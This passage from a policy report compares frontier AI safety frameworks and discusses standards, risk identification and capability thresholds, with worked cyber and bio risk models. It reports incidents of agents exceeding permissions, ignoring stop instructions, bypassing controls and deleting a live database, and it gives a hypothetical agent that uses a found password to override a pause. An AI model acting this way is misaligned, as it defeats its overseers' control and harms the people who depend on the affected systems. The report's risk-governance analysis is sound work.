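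The totals make the companies look more alike than they are. METR counted capability thresholds as present in xAI's framework, which describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". It also counted them for Magic, a start-up that gives illustrative thresholds and promises detailed tests later. Firm commitments under the same heading can also differ. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. The table covers only published intentions, so it does not show how many companies carried them out.

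Agreement has also weakened as more companies have joined. In August 2024 every framework that METR studied used capability thresholds, compared with nine of twelve in December 2025. American companies wrote nine of those twelve frameworks, and companies in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates wrote the others. A practice that appears in all twelve may therefore still be unfamiliar to developers in China or the EU. The companies also did not reach their views independently, because setting thresholds was part of the Seoul commitments.

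Wide use can also mislead when companies share a weak practice simply because it is easy to adopt. All twelve frameworks include a promise to update the framework, which takes almost no effort. Only seven include full elicitation, although a dangerous-capability test means little without it. Full elicitation takes skilled staff and computing time, and it may produce a result that delays a product. Ease does not explain the whole pattern, since eleven frameworks cover protecting weights from sophisticated thieves, which is expensive. But companies also have a commercial reason to keep their weights from competitors. Before treating popularity as a recommendation, a committee should ask whether companies would have adopted the practice for reasons unrelated to safety.

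A rare practice may still be worth standardising. If a method is useful to the public but costly to the first company that adopts it, few companies will adopt it until all of them have to. One or two serious trials should be enough to show whether such a method works.

### Is there evidence that it works?

There is little evidence on how well most practices work. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, found limited evidence on how effective risk management measures are in the real world.

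It is hard to tell whether a practice works, partly because the worst harms are rare. If a developer installs a filter against questions about biological weapons and no attack follows that year, the developer has learned almost nothing about the filter, because there would probably have been no attack without it either. A standards committee that waited for statistics on such attacks would wait until after a disaster, so it has to accept evidence about individual safeguards and tests instead. Developers can hire people to try to get past a filter and count how many succeed. They can also check a test of a model's hacking ability by running it on last year's model, whose abilities users have had time to discover, and seeing whether the test would have found those abilities before release.

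Evidence is harder to get for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, sets of test cases meant to show whether a model behaves as its developer intended. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on these benchmarks. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Alignment benchmarks are widely used despite little evidence that they work, so a standard that treated a good score as proof of safety would be a mistake.

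Evidence also goes out of date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who develop safety benchmarks, reports that the field has no established norms for retiring, revising or supplementing a benchmark. It recommends that academics and companies agree together on the conditions for making these changes. A standard that names a particular benchmark should therefore specify when to stop using it, for example once most new models get nearly full marks or once its questions appear in training data.

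A committee should require more evidence for a practice that is burdensome or that could do serious harm if it fails. Publishing the number of attempts a model had in a test takes little effort and does little harm even if few people use the information. A rule that lets a developer release a model because it passed one test needs much stronger evidence, since a faulty test could allow a dangerous model into wide use.

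### Does it fit established risk management?

A practice fits if it has a recognisable role in one of the five steps of risk management. Auditors and regulators in other industries already know these steps, so they can see what a practice is for and what it leaves undone. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards, including ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971 for medical devices. It found that the company frameworks and the standards each contained useful material that the other lacked.

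The frameworks were weakest at explaining how a capability relates to risk. They seldom translated capability thresholds into a likelihood and severity of harm. Some companies number their thresholds, but it is unclear whether level 4 for weapons represents as much risk as level 4 for automated AI research. The companies also gave few reasons for setting thresholds where they did. Anthropic was among the most explicit. It said it had loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, though this explains the format more than why a given ability belongs at a given level.

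The frameworks mostly began with a fixed list of dangers, while the standards call for a systematic search that covers sources of risk, possible events, people who might be harmed and gaps in knowledge. Most frameworks also left it unclear whether the responsible staff would have enough resources, a point the standards stress. Another gap concerned comparisons with similar products. Meta sensibly saves work by using comparable models to decide which tests to run. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically assess how the differences between the devices could affect hazardous situations. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI developers do anything equivalent.

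The standards give little guidance on several methods that frontier developers have devised. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and assesses it more deeply only if it finds them, which saves effort when there are many dangers to cover. Guide 51 gives detailed advice on risk analysis but does not mention this kind of screening. Google gives models extra tools during tests so that the results better reflect the products people will build with them. Some company frameworks also provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address, and for testing by outsiders, which risk management standards rarely mention. These standards also rarely mention safeguards such as misuse filters and staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model.

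When a practice does not fit the general standards, the committee has to decide whether the practice or the standards should change. If a company has outsiders test its model and the standards have no provision for this, the standards need a new clause. But if a company sets a threshold without explaining what harm would follow from crossing it, the practice is incomplete, and adopting it more widely would spread the omission.

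Some practices score well on fit although few companies use them. Guide 51 tells suppliers to assess risk both before and after they apply safeguards, which separates the choice of safeguards from the decision to release. Microsoft does this, but Ziosi and colleagues found the distinction less common elsewhere. Other industries have used the practice for decades, so it is a stronger candidate for a common standard than its limited use among AI developers suggests.

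### Can an outsider check it?

A standard has to be specific enough for an assessor to tell whether a company has met it, and many current practices are not. Several companies promise a "holistic" risk assessment in their frameworks without explaining what that involves, so an assessor could not confirm or reject a claim to have done one. Meta's framework is easier to check on one point, because it ties each level of risk to a decision to stop development, withhold the model, or release it. An outsider who knows the level Meta assigned to a model can see whether the company made the matching decision.

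Cotra thinks people are discussing audits of AI companies before there is enough to audit, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone else could verify or falsify. If one company says its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and another says its safeguards are adequate, an auditor cannot compare the two claims or show that either is wrong. On this view, a shared format for such claims has to come before certification.

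Secrecy is a separate obstacle. According to *Between Rigor and Reality*, people from industry say they rely heavily on internal evaluations, which they seldom share or open to outside scrutiny. They often update these tests using user logs and red-teaming. The tests may therefore be better than public benchmarks that models have already seen, but outsiders have less reason to trust them. The study recommends that companies at least publish high-level descriptions of their methods. Other developers could then criticise the approach without seeing the questions, though they could not tell from the description whether the company had followed it.

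Even within a single practice, some parts are easier for an outsider to check than others. In the coding model's hacking test, logs would show how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. Judging whether the testers tried hard enough takes an expert, and two experts might disagree. Judging whether the model is safe to release is harder still. A standard can start with the logs, as long as nobody presents complete logs as a finding that the model is safe. Starting there carries some risk because companies tend to put effort into whatever assessors look at, so an expert should at least sample the parts that a checklist misses.

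### What to do when a practice is not ready

In their 2026 survey of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues argue that different types of problem call for different responses. They sort the obstacles by cause: scientists do not agree, a practice conflicts with established risk management, or developers do not carry out a practice properly even though the science and the fit with risk management are adequate. They leave specific solutions to the people closest to each problem. The remedies below follow from these causes.

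When experts disagree about the science, more research is needed. A committee cannot produce a reliable way to estimate losses from a model's score on a hacking test by voting for one. A standard can still require developers to state their assumptions so that researchers can test them. But if the committee chose a formula now, companies would build their procedures around it and have a reason to defend it later.

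When a practice conflicts with existing standards, AI experts and risk management experts have to reconcile the two. For example, suppliers following Guide 51 define a product's intended use, which is hard to do for a general-purpose model. More experiments would not help much with this. The standard's drafters could ask developers to define uses by the type of ability and access involved, such as writing code with permission to run it, and to revise the list as they learn how customers use the model. Developers would also have to change their practices, for instance by describing how they search for dangers they did not originally list.

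If a method is sound but developers apply it badly or not at all, the remedy is better implementation. This is probably true of documentation. Model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits, have existed for years, but Ziosi and colleagues report that adoption is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. Templates, trained staff and a customer or regulator who rejects incomplete cards would help more than another study of whether model cards are a good idea.

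Misjudging why a practice isn't ready wastes time. A company that dislikes a requirement may say the science is unsettled when the obstacle is cost, and a regulator may blame poor implementation when the method itself doesn't work. One way to find out is to have a few capable teams carry out the practice with enough money and time. If they get consistent and useful results, the obstacle is probably implementation. If their results disagree even though they followed the practice properly, the science needs more work.

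A practice with few known problems is not necessarily ready to become a standard either, because researchers may not have studied it closely. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the areas where they found few open problems may simply be poorly explored. Evaluations draw many complaints partly because so many people run them.

### How incentives shape expert agreement

Committees often rely on expert judgement when evidence is limited, and a Delphi study is a structured way to collect that judgement. Experts rate proposals separately, see a summary of how the others answered, and then rate the proposals again. Because they usually answer anonymously, a famous professor or a large company has less chance to influence the others. However, the method measures agreement, and experts can agree on a practice that does not work.

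The outcome also depends on which proposals are considered. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on reporting AI evaluations, shows how much work selecting them can take. Its reviewers extracted recommendations from earlier literature, and two people independently classified each one. The reviewers grouped the recommendations mainly by stage of work and purpose, revised the groups after experts commented, and produced a framework for a later Delphi study. Even this careful procedure could easily miss practices that companies use but have never published.

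Evaluators have begun to turn consensus-building exercises into guidance. In June 2026, a group called Evals-Consensus released recommendations after a public consultation and a Delphi study, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). The recommendations cover how to construct, document, maintain and use evaluations, and how to report the results. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a statement supporting them.

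A panel's votes may reflect who pays for a practice as well as how useful it is. Suppose a Delphi panel votes on two proposals. One would require evaluators to pilot each evaluation on a small scale before relying on it. The other would require a readiness check that someone outside the team could verify.

Both proposals look sensible. If testers piloted the simulated break-in on an older model, they might find a misconfigured server that no model could have got past. Without the pilot, they might conclude from the broken test that a new model was harmless. An externally verifiable check would let a regulator confirm from the pilot's records that the testers had found and repaired the fault.

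The burdens and benefits of a proposed practice fall on different groups. A developer has to spend staff time on a pilot and may have to delay a release, and a university team may have no budget for one. An external check also requires the developer to show its records to someone who might find mistakes. Regulators and the public get most of the benefit, and independent evaluators may get paid work. Each group therefore has a reason to vote for or against the proposals apart from whether they would improve evaluations. Practices that demand little of anyone are much easier to agree on, so a list of agreed items may favour them.

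Participants may also split for reasons other than self-interest. Models change so quickly that a test could become obsolete during a long pilot, and giving outsiders access to a biological test could leak dangerous questions. A committee can separate these objections from complaints about cost by changing the proposal and asking participants again. It could offer public money for pilots, limit them to a few days, or let one cleared reviewer inspect the records in confidence. Participants who objected to the expense or the security risk should then be willing to reconsider. If a group still opposes the check after the committee has addressed its stated objections, the committee should give that opposition less weight.

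The body deciding which practices become standards should also look at each group's votes separately. An overall majority can hide that nearly everyone who would have to undergo a check voted against it, or that a practice passed only because the panel included many people who would never have to pay for it. Where the groups remain divided, a trial with a few volunteer developers would give voters some evidence for the next round.

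## Identifying the risks to be managed

Risk identification comes before testing because a developer can only test a model for dangers that someone has thought of. If the developer leaves a danger off its list, nobody will design a test or a safeguard for it.

In established risk management, the list of identified risks usually goes into a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also record the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used, and every later change. An outsider can then tell whether the developer considered a risk and rejected it or never thought of it.

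### Sources, events and consequences

Many lists of AI risks mix causes with effects. Deception is a model behavior, a cyberattack is an event, and job losses are a consequence, so a list that contains all three may include one danger twice and omit another. Risk managers distinguish risk sources, events and consequences. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. An event is a change in circumstances, such as an intruder getting into a network, and a consequence is an outcome of the event, such as a clinic losing its records. Risk sources that can do harm by their nature, such as pathogens, are called hazards. Other sources, such as confusion over who can stop a release, are harmless in themselves.

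The EU Code of Practice divides the sources of risk from frontier models into capabilities, propensities, affordances and other factors, including the model's configuration and context. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as making up facts. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running programs or sending email.

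The people who might misuse a model are also a source of risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts the possible misusers of an open-weight model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. It also points out that these groups help each other. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it. A risk register that considered each group separately would therefore underestimate what ordinary users can do.

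### Methods for finding risks

The method that takes the least work is to start from a taxonomy, an existing sorted list of risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024) combines many earlier classifications in one database and sorts the entries in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether the act was intentional, and when in the model's life it happened. The domain taxonomy records the area of harm, such as privacy or weapons development. A developer can go through the entries, keep those that could apply to its model and give a reason for each one it drops. This catches known risks that a small team would forget, but not risks that nobody has published, and Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that taxonomies can look more complete than they are. Entries also tend to be too general to test. For example, "cyberattack" does not specify who is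 attacking what, or which part of the attack the model makes easier.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how developers build threat scenarios with experts in fields such as biosecurity. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute, or start from the model's abilities and ask what harm they might enable. The best exercises do both. Analysts then narrow the scenario to a type of attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, the abilities the model would contribute and the other tools involved. A poorly trained group making a known chemical weapon and experts designing a new pathogen are separate scenarios because each group needs different help.

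The experts also look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of practical laboratory skills. If biologists believe that novices fail mainly because they lack these skills, the developer knows to test whether the model can make up for that lack. But the experts may be wrong about the bottleneck, and there are few past cases to check their judgment against. Threat scenarios also work best for risks that involve an attacker, so they can easily miss accidents.

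Engineers in other industries have methods for finding accidents. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that AI developers have applied few of the principles that safety-critical industries have refined over decades. Ziosi and colleagues describe several techniques that could transfer:

- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process and asks what would cause the deviation and what would follow.
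- The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a guided brainstorming session built on "what if" questions.
- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers divide a system into parts and list how each could fail.
- In a fishbone analysis, they start from an unwanted event and draw its possible causes as the bones of a fish.

A HAZOP team studying a coding agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might examine the instruction to stop. The guide word "no" would lead them to ask what happens if the instruction never arrives, and "less" what happens if the agent stops only some of its tasks. A workshop on cyberattacks would probably never reach such mundane questions. However, engineers designed these methods for systems with known parts and a known purpose, and a frontier model has neither. The methods also handle interactions badly. For example, a fishbone diagram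 is poorly suited to risks that arise when competing developers push each other to release early. One proposed adaptation starts from the model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances instead of its parts.

Red teaming can find risks that nobody listed, provided the red team has time to explore instead of just following a script. It is especially useful for agents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in China, cites tests in simulated operating systems and databases where some models exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop. Testers may miss this behaviour if they examine a model without tools. The report also cites incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had set up some hacking tests incorrectly, so its models could reach and affect outside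 systems, and an OpenAI model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. A developer who listed only the ways customers could misuse a model would have overlooked the risk from the tests themselves. Red teams are still limited by their time, access and imagination, and they have little chance of discovering harm that builds up over years.

After releasing a model, developers can monitor how people use it and read incident databases to learn from other companies' failures. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many of these databases rely on voluntary reports, so they contain the events that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or the most severe. A database also records a catastrophe only after it has happened, when it is too late to prevent it. Developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for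 abuse of similar models that companies host themselves and checking the altered versions that people post publicly, but neither method would reveal a copy that someone runs in private.

A developer therefore needs several of these methods. If money is short, a taxonomy plus one HAZOP-style session would cover a wider range of risks than a second threat scenario about the same weapon.

### How the main lists compare

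International bodies and companies have already listed the most important risks. The EU Code names four, which are cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. METR (2025) drew mainly on the Code to produce a model safety framework that covers the same four risks and includes a search for others. The Frontier Model Forum lists three risk domains. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of their framework in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks, and for some of these it sets "red lines", outcomes that the developer must treat as unacceptable. A World Internet Conference report sorts risks into five areas. Its contributors include many Chinese companies and universities, as well as the University of Cambridge, the British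 Standards Institution and Smart Africa, but it does not represent any government.

| Risk | EU Code | Frontier Model Forum | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Red lines | Misuse and crime; catastrophic risks |
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | Red line | Misuse and crime |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as autonomous behaviour | Red line | Catastrophic risks |
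| Manipulation | Named | Absent | Red line | Information integrity |
| Failures of AI in essential services | Not named separately | Absent | Accidents, no separate red line | Critical systems |
| Slow effects on jobs, education and society | Not named separately | Absent | Systemic risks, no separate red line | Social cognition and structure |

All four lists include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Chinese officials have named similar dangers. Two bodies under China's internet regulator issued version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covered both access to weapons knowledge and loss of human control (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Version 3.0 replaced it in September 2026.

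Agreement on "loss of control" may be shallower than the table suggests, because the term covers several risks. The Shanghai laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), assesses strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The Frontier Model Forum's domain covers models that pursue goals nobody gave them and systems that rapidly improve themselves. Two developers could therefore both report that they had checked for loss of control when they had tested for different behaviours.

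Disagreement is clearest over manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum considers its frameworks most useful for risks where the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible. Political persuasion fits the first and last conditions poorly, because propagandists could already persuade people without AI and public opinion usually moves slowly. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can match human-written content in experiments on influence, which suggests that the added danger lies mainly in lower cost and greater volume. That could be enough to swing a close election, and an election is hard to reverse, so the Forum's conditions do not clearly exclude manipulation.

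The absence of manipulation from the industry list also affects individual companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI half marks for its coverage of known risks, partly because the company left out persuasion and automated AI research without giving a reason. However, adding manipulation to every list would achieve little. The EU and China both have documents that treat it as a danger, but what one government calls manipulation another may consider ordinary criticism. To test for it in the same way, developers would need a narrower definition, such as one based on deception and fake identities.

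### One scenario in two lists

Suppose a water company uses the coding model as an agent to maintain the software that controls its pumps. The agent is capable of rewriting that software. It has a propensity to work around obstacles when it should stop and ask. Its affordances include access to the live system, and someone has left an administrator's password in a file it can read.

During an inspection, an engineer tells the agent to pause all updates. The event occurs when the agent uses the password to get around the pause and installs an unfinished update. The consequences are that the pumps stop for two days and a hospital runs short of water. A similar but milder incident happened in July 2025, when, according to the World Internet Conference, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause code changes.

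Under the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy, the scenario counts as advanced autonomous behaviour because the system acted against human intentions. But it might fall outside the taxonomy, since the Forum is concerned with severe harm to many people or losses in the tens of billions of dollars. The World Internet Conference would classify it under critical system risks because the harm was to an essential service.

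The choice of heading affects who acts. Someone who reads "autonomous behaviour" will ask the developer whether the model tends to evade instructions to stop. Someone who reads "critical systems" will ask the water company why the agent could reach the live pumps and whether staff could run them by hand. All of these questions need answers. If an extortionist had directed the agent, the Forum's heading would change to cyber threats, although the hospital's water shortage would be the same.

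Countries could avoid this problem without choosing one list if each register recorded the source, event and consequence in separate fields. A regulator could then sort the same entry under either heading.

### A short list or a long one

Supporters of a short list want common rules to cover only the few risks that could be catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum argues that governments generally acknowledge these risks, and that some already fall under international laws and norms, whereas culture shapes how people see many other AI harms. These risks also suit methods from safety engineering, such as technical tests and fixed limits. A short list also helps developers focus, since one that had to cover fifty risks might write a paragraph on each and investigate none of them properly. The *International AI Safety Report* moved in this direction in 2026, narrowing its scope to risks at the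 frontier of AI capabilities and dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because a UN panel was going to cover the broader concerns.

That panel's list is much longer, with headings that include economic effects, human rights, democracy and child safety (UN News, 2026). The panel has published only a preliminary report so far, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. A government whose citizens lose money to voice-cloning scams every week has good reason to ask why an international standard should begin with events that have never happened.

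Incident records partly support that complaint. The World Internet Conference report cites an OECD monitor that found about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in media reports in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Because the monitor relies on media reports, part of the increase may come from greater press interest. The report finds substantial actual harm from crime and false information, but its evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. The lack of past catastrophes is weak evidence about the risks of models that did not exist a year ago.

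Only some social harms are too vague to test, although some supporters of a short list say this of social harms in general. The World Internet Conference describes a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. After losing access to it, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used the AI tools. A developer could run a similar trial before selling a tutor to schools. Effects on employment are harder to test. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. It could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, and no developer could work out how much of the fall was due to its own model.

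The short list also reflects the developers who wrote it. Their criteria prioritise sudden harm over slow harm, however large the slow harm becomes, and their products may already be contributing to many of the harms left out. This makes the criteria a poor basis for deciding what governments should care about, though it doesn't make them wrong for deciding when to halt a release, which is what company frameworks are for.

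Much of the dispute disappears if different risks on a list can lead to different duties. The World Internet Conference recommends tests before deployment for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, rapid response for frequent but localised harms such as fraud, and long-term monitoring for effects that build up gradually. A developer could then have a short list of risks it must test for before release and a longer list it must monitor. Governments would have to do much of the monitoring, because a developer has no labour statistics and cannot see what happens in classrooms.

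### What a common standard could require now

A standard could begin with a core list of risks that every frontier developer must consider: CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. It could break loss of control down into named behaviours such as deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Manipulation has enough support to be on the list, but with a weaker requirement. Until there is an agreed definition of manipulation, a developer could either assess it or publish its reasons for not doing so.

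The standard should also require a documented search for further risks. Every developer could do the following today:

- check at least one public taxonomy and give a reason for each major category it excludes;
- build threat scenarios with outside experts for the core risks;
- run one structured hazard analysis that assumes no attacker;
- give a red team time to explore without a script;
- record the source, event and consequence of each risk, along with the date and the people consulted.

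The people consulted should include some from countries where the model will be widely used but where the developer has no staff. They may know, for example, that local banks confirm payments by voice call, which makes voice cloning much more dangerous there.

A single search for risks will soon be out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after a material change in the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. The risk register should also be reopened after any of these changes, or after a serious incident with a similar model.

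An assessor could check that the register existed before the test results came in, that the sessions took place and that each exclusion has a reason, but could not certify that the register lists every risk. Developers could reduce this problem by sharing the non-sensitive parts of their registers with the body that maintains the core list. If several developers independently found the same new risk, that body would have good grounds to add it.

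## Estimating risk and setting limits on it

After listing the risks, a developer has to estimate the size of each one and decide whether to accept it. The limit on what it accepts can be a risk threshold, such as 50 expected deaths a year, or a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Expected deaths are the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability, so a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 50.

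### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, which defines how much harm is too much. It then builds a risk model that traces how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and uses the model to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold.

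Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Without AI, each group has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected toll is 50 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 50 deaths a year. A new AI system raises the chance to 0.3% and the expected toll to 150, adding 100 deaths a year. If the regulator's limit is 50 added deaths a year, it will refuse the release. The regulator can also use this limit to set a capability threshold. Each extra 0.1 percentage points of success adds 50 expected deaths, so the system may raise the chance to 0.2% at most, and the threshold is the test result that corresponds to that chance.

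A regulator in another country believes that only five groups a year would attempt the attack. It estimates that the same system would add 10 deaths, so it approves the release. The two regulators have the same test result and the same limit, and they agree on how deadly the attack would be. But the second would let an AI system raise the chance of success to 1.1% before objecting.

Better tests of the AI system would not settle the regulators' disagreement, because it is about the attackers. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might want to cause harm. Neither can make a good estimate alone.

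The regulators also have to agree on a baseline. Suppose a rival's system has already raised the chance of success to 0.3%. A second system with the same ability adds 100 deaths compared with a world without AI, but none compared with a world that includes the rival's system, so with the latter baseline it would pass any limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents this, but it may lead a regulator to block a model that makes no practical difference because attackers already have an equivalent.

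### Why companies mostly use capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues consider capability test results much less uncertain than risk estimates, which also depend on how many people would misuse the model. This is the main argument for basing decisions on capabilities.

Under the EU Code of Practice, companies must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may also add estimates of risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither text specifies what level of capability is too high.

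Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that if a company relies on capabilities and never estimates the risk, it cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. Its capability threshold may also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

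Companies also word their thresholds so differently that the same ability can have different consequences at different companies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to an outcome, additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's "High" level refers to what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic never settled on a level for cyberattacks and dropped them from the thresholds in its safety framework in February 2026.

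Two months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models that could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but the company's framework had no cyber threshold, so its policy did not oblige it to take precautions, though it could still choose to.

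### What compute thresholds are for

Laws often start from the amount of computation used to train a model, as the EU does with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training computation is a poor guide to risk, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do and who can use them. But a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

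Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. Capability and risk thresholds then determine what the developer must do. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. A general-purpose model above the Act's compute threshold counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

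Setting the filter too high leaves dangerous models unexamined, which is usually a worse mistake than setting it too low and putting some harmless models through unnecessary checks. The 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York is probably too high already, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it.

### How analysts build a risk model

Murray and colleagues built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model, they calculated the expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

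They estimated the chance of success by breaking the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. An attacker must succeed at every step, so the analyst estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have worked, and multiplies them. If an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time. An AI system that makes the first step certain only doubles this to 4%, while one that raises the chance of the last step to 50% increases it to 10%, so analysts need to know which step AI makes easier.

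Sometimes attackers have several ways to complete a step and need only one to work. If a deceptive email has a 30% chance of working, exploiting a software flaw has a 20% chance, and the two are independent, an attacker who tries both has a 44% chance that at least one works. An analyst who considers only the email will underestimate the risk.

Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline without AI from statistics and case studies published by government agencies, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, they used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). They asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that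 the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

This took so much work that the experts covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model simulate five experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

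A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. A computer picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. After many repetitions, the results show how widely the loss could vary. The estimates also form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability at each point depends on the points that feed into it. Analysts can change one assumption, such as the AI system's test score, and see how the estimated loss changes.

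In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in autumn 2025 increased the estimated risk, but the size of the increase was much less clear. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase were in some cases more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The humans also disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

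Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they are right, since most of the scenarios rely on simulated experts. In two scenarios AI appeared to reduce the risk, which they attribute partly to the language model. Its ranges were narrower than the baseline's and so left out some of the largest losses.

Such models also become outdated quickly. By July 2026 the best AI systems solved about 93% of Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, so the benchmark could barely distinguish between them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists scarce data, rapid change and the spread of attacks between connected systems among the main difficulties of modelling cyber risk. Insurers still want estimates in dollars because they have to set a price even when the data are poor.

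A rough model can still show which decisions matter. Anterola and colleagues estimated that publicly releasing an AI system as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime losses. To keep the added loss below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. Most of the inputs were their own judgement, and they counted no benefit to defenders. The estimate for a public release stayed above $1 billion across their whole range for current losses, from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They were less confident that restricting access to approved customers would keep the added loss below that threshold.

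### An estimate for biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled one narrow danger, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. The model has six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share whom the authorities would catch or something else would stop;
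- the share who would try in a given year;
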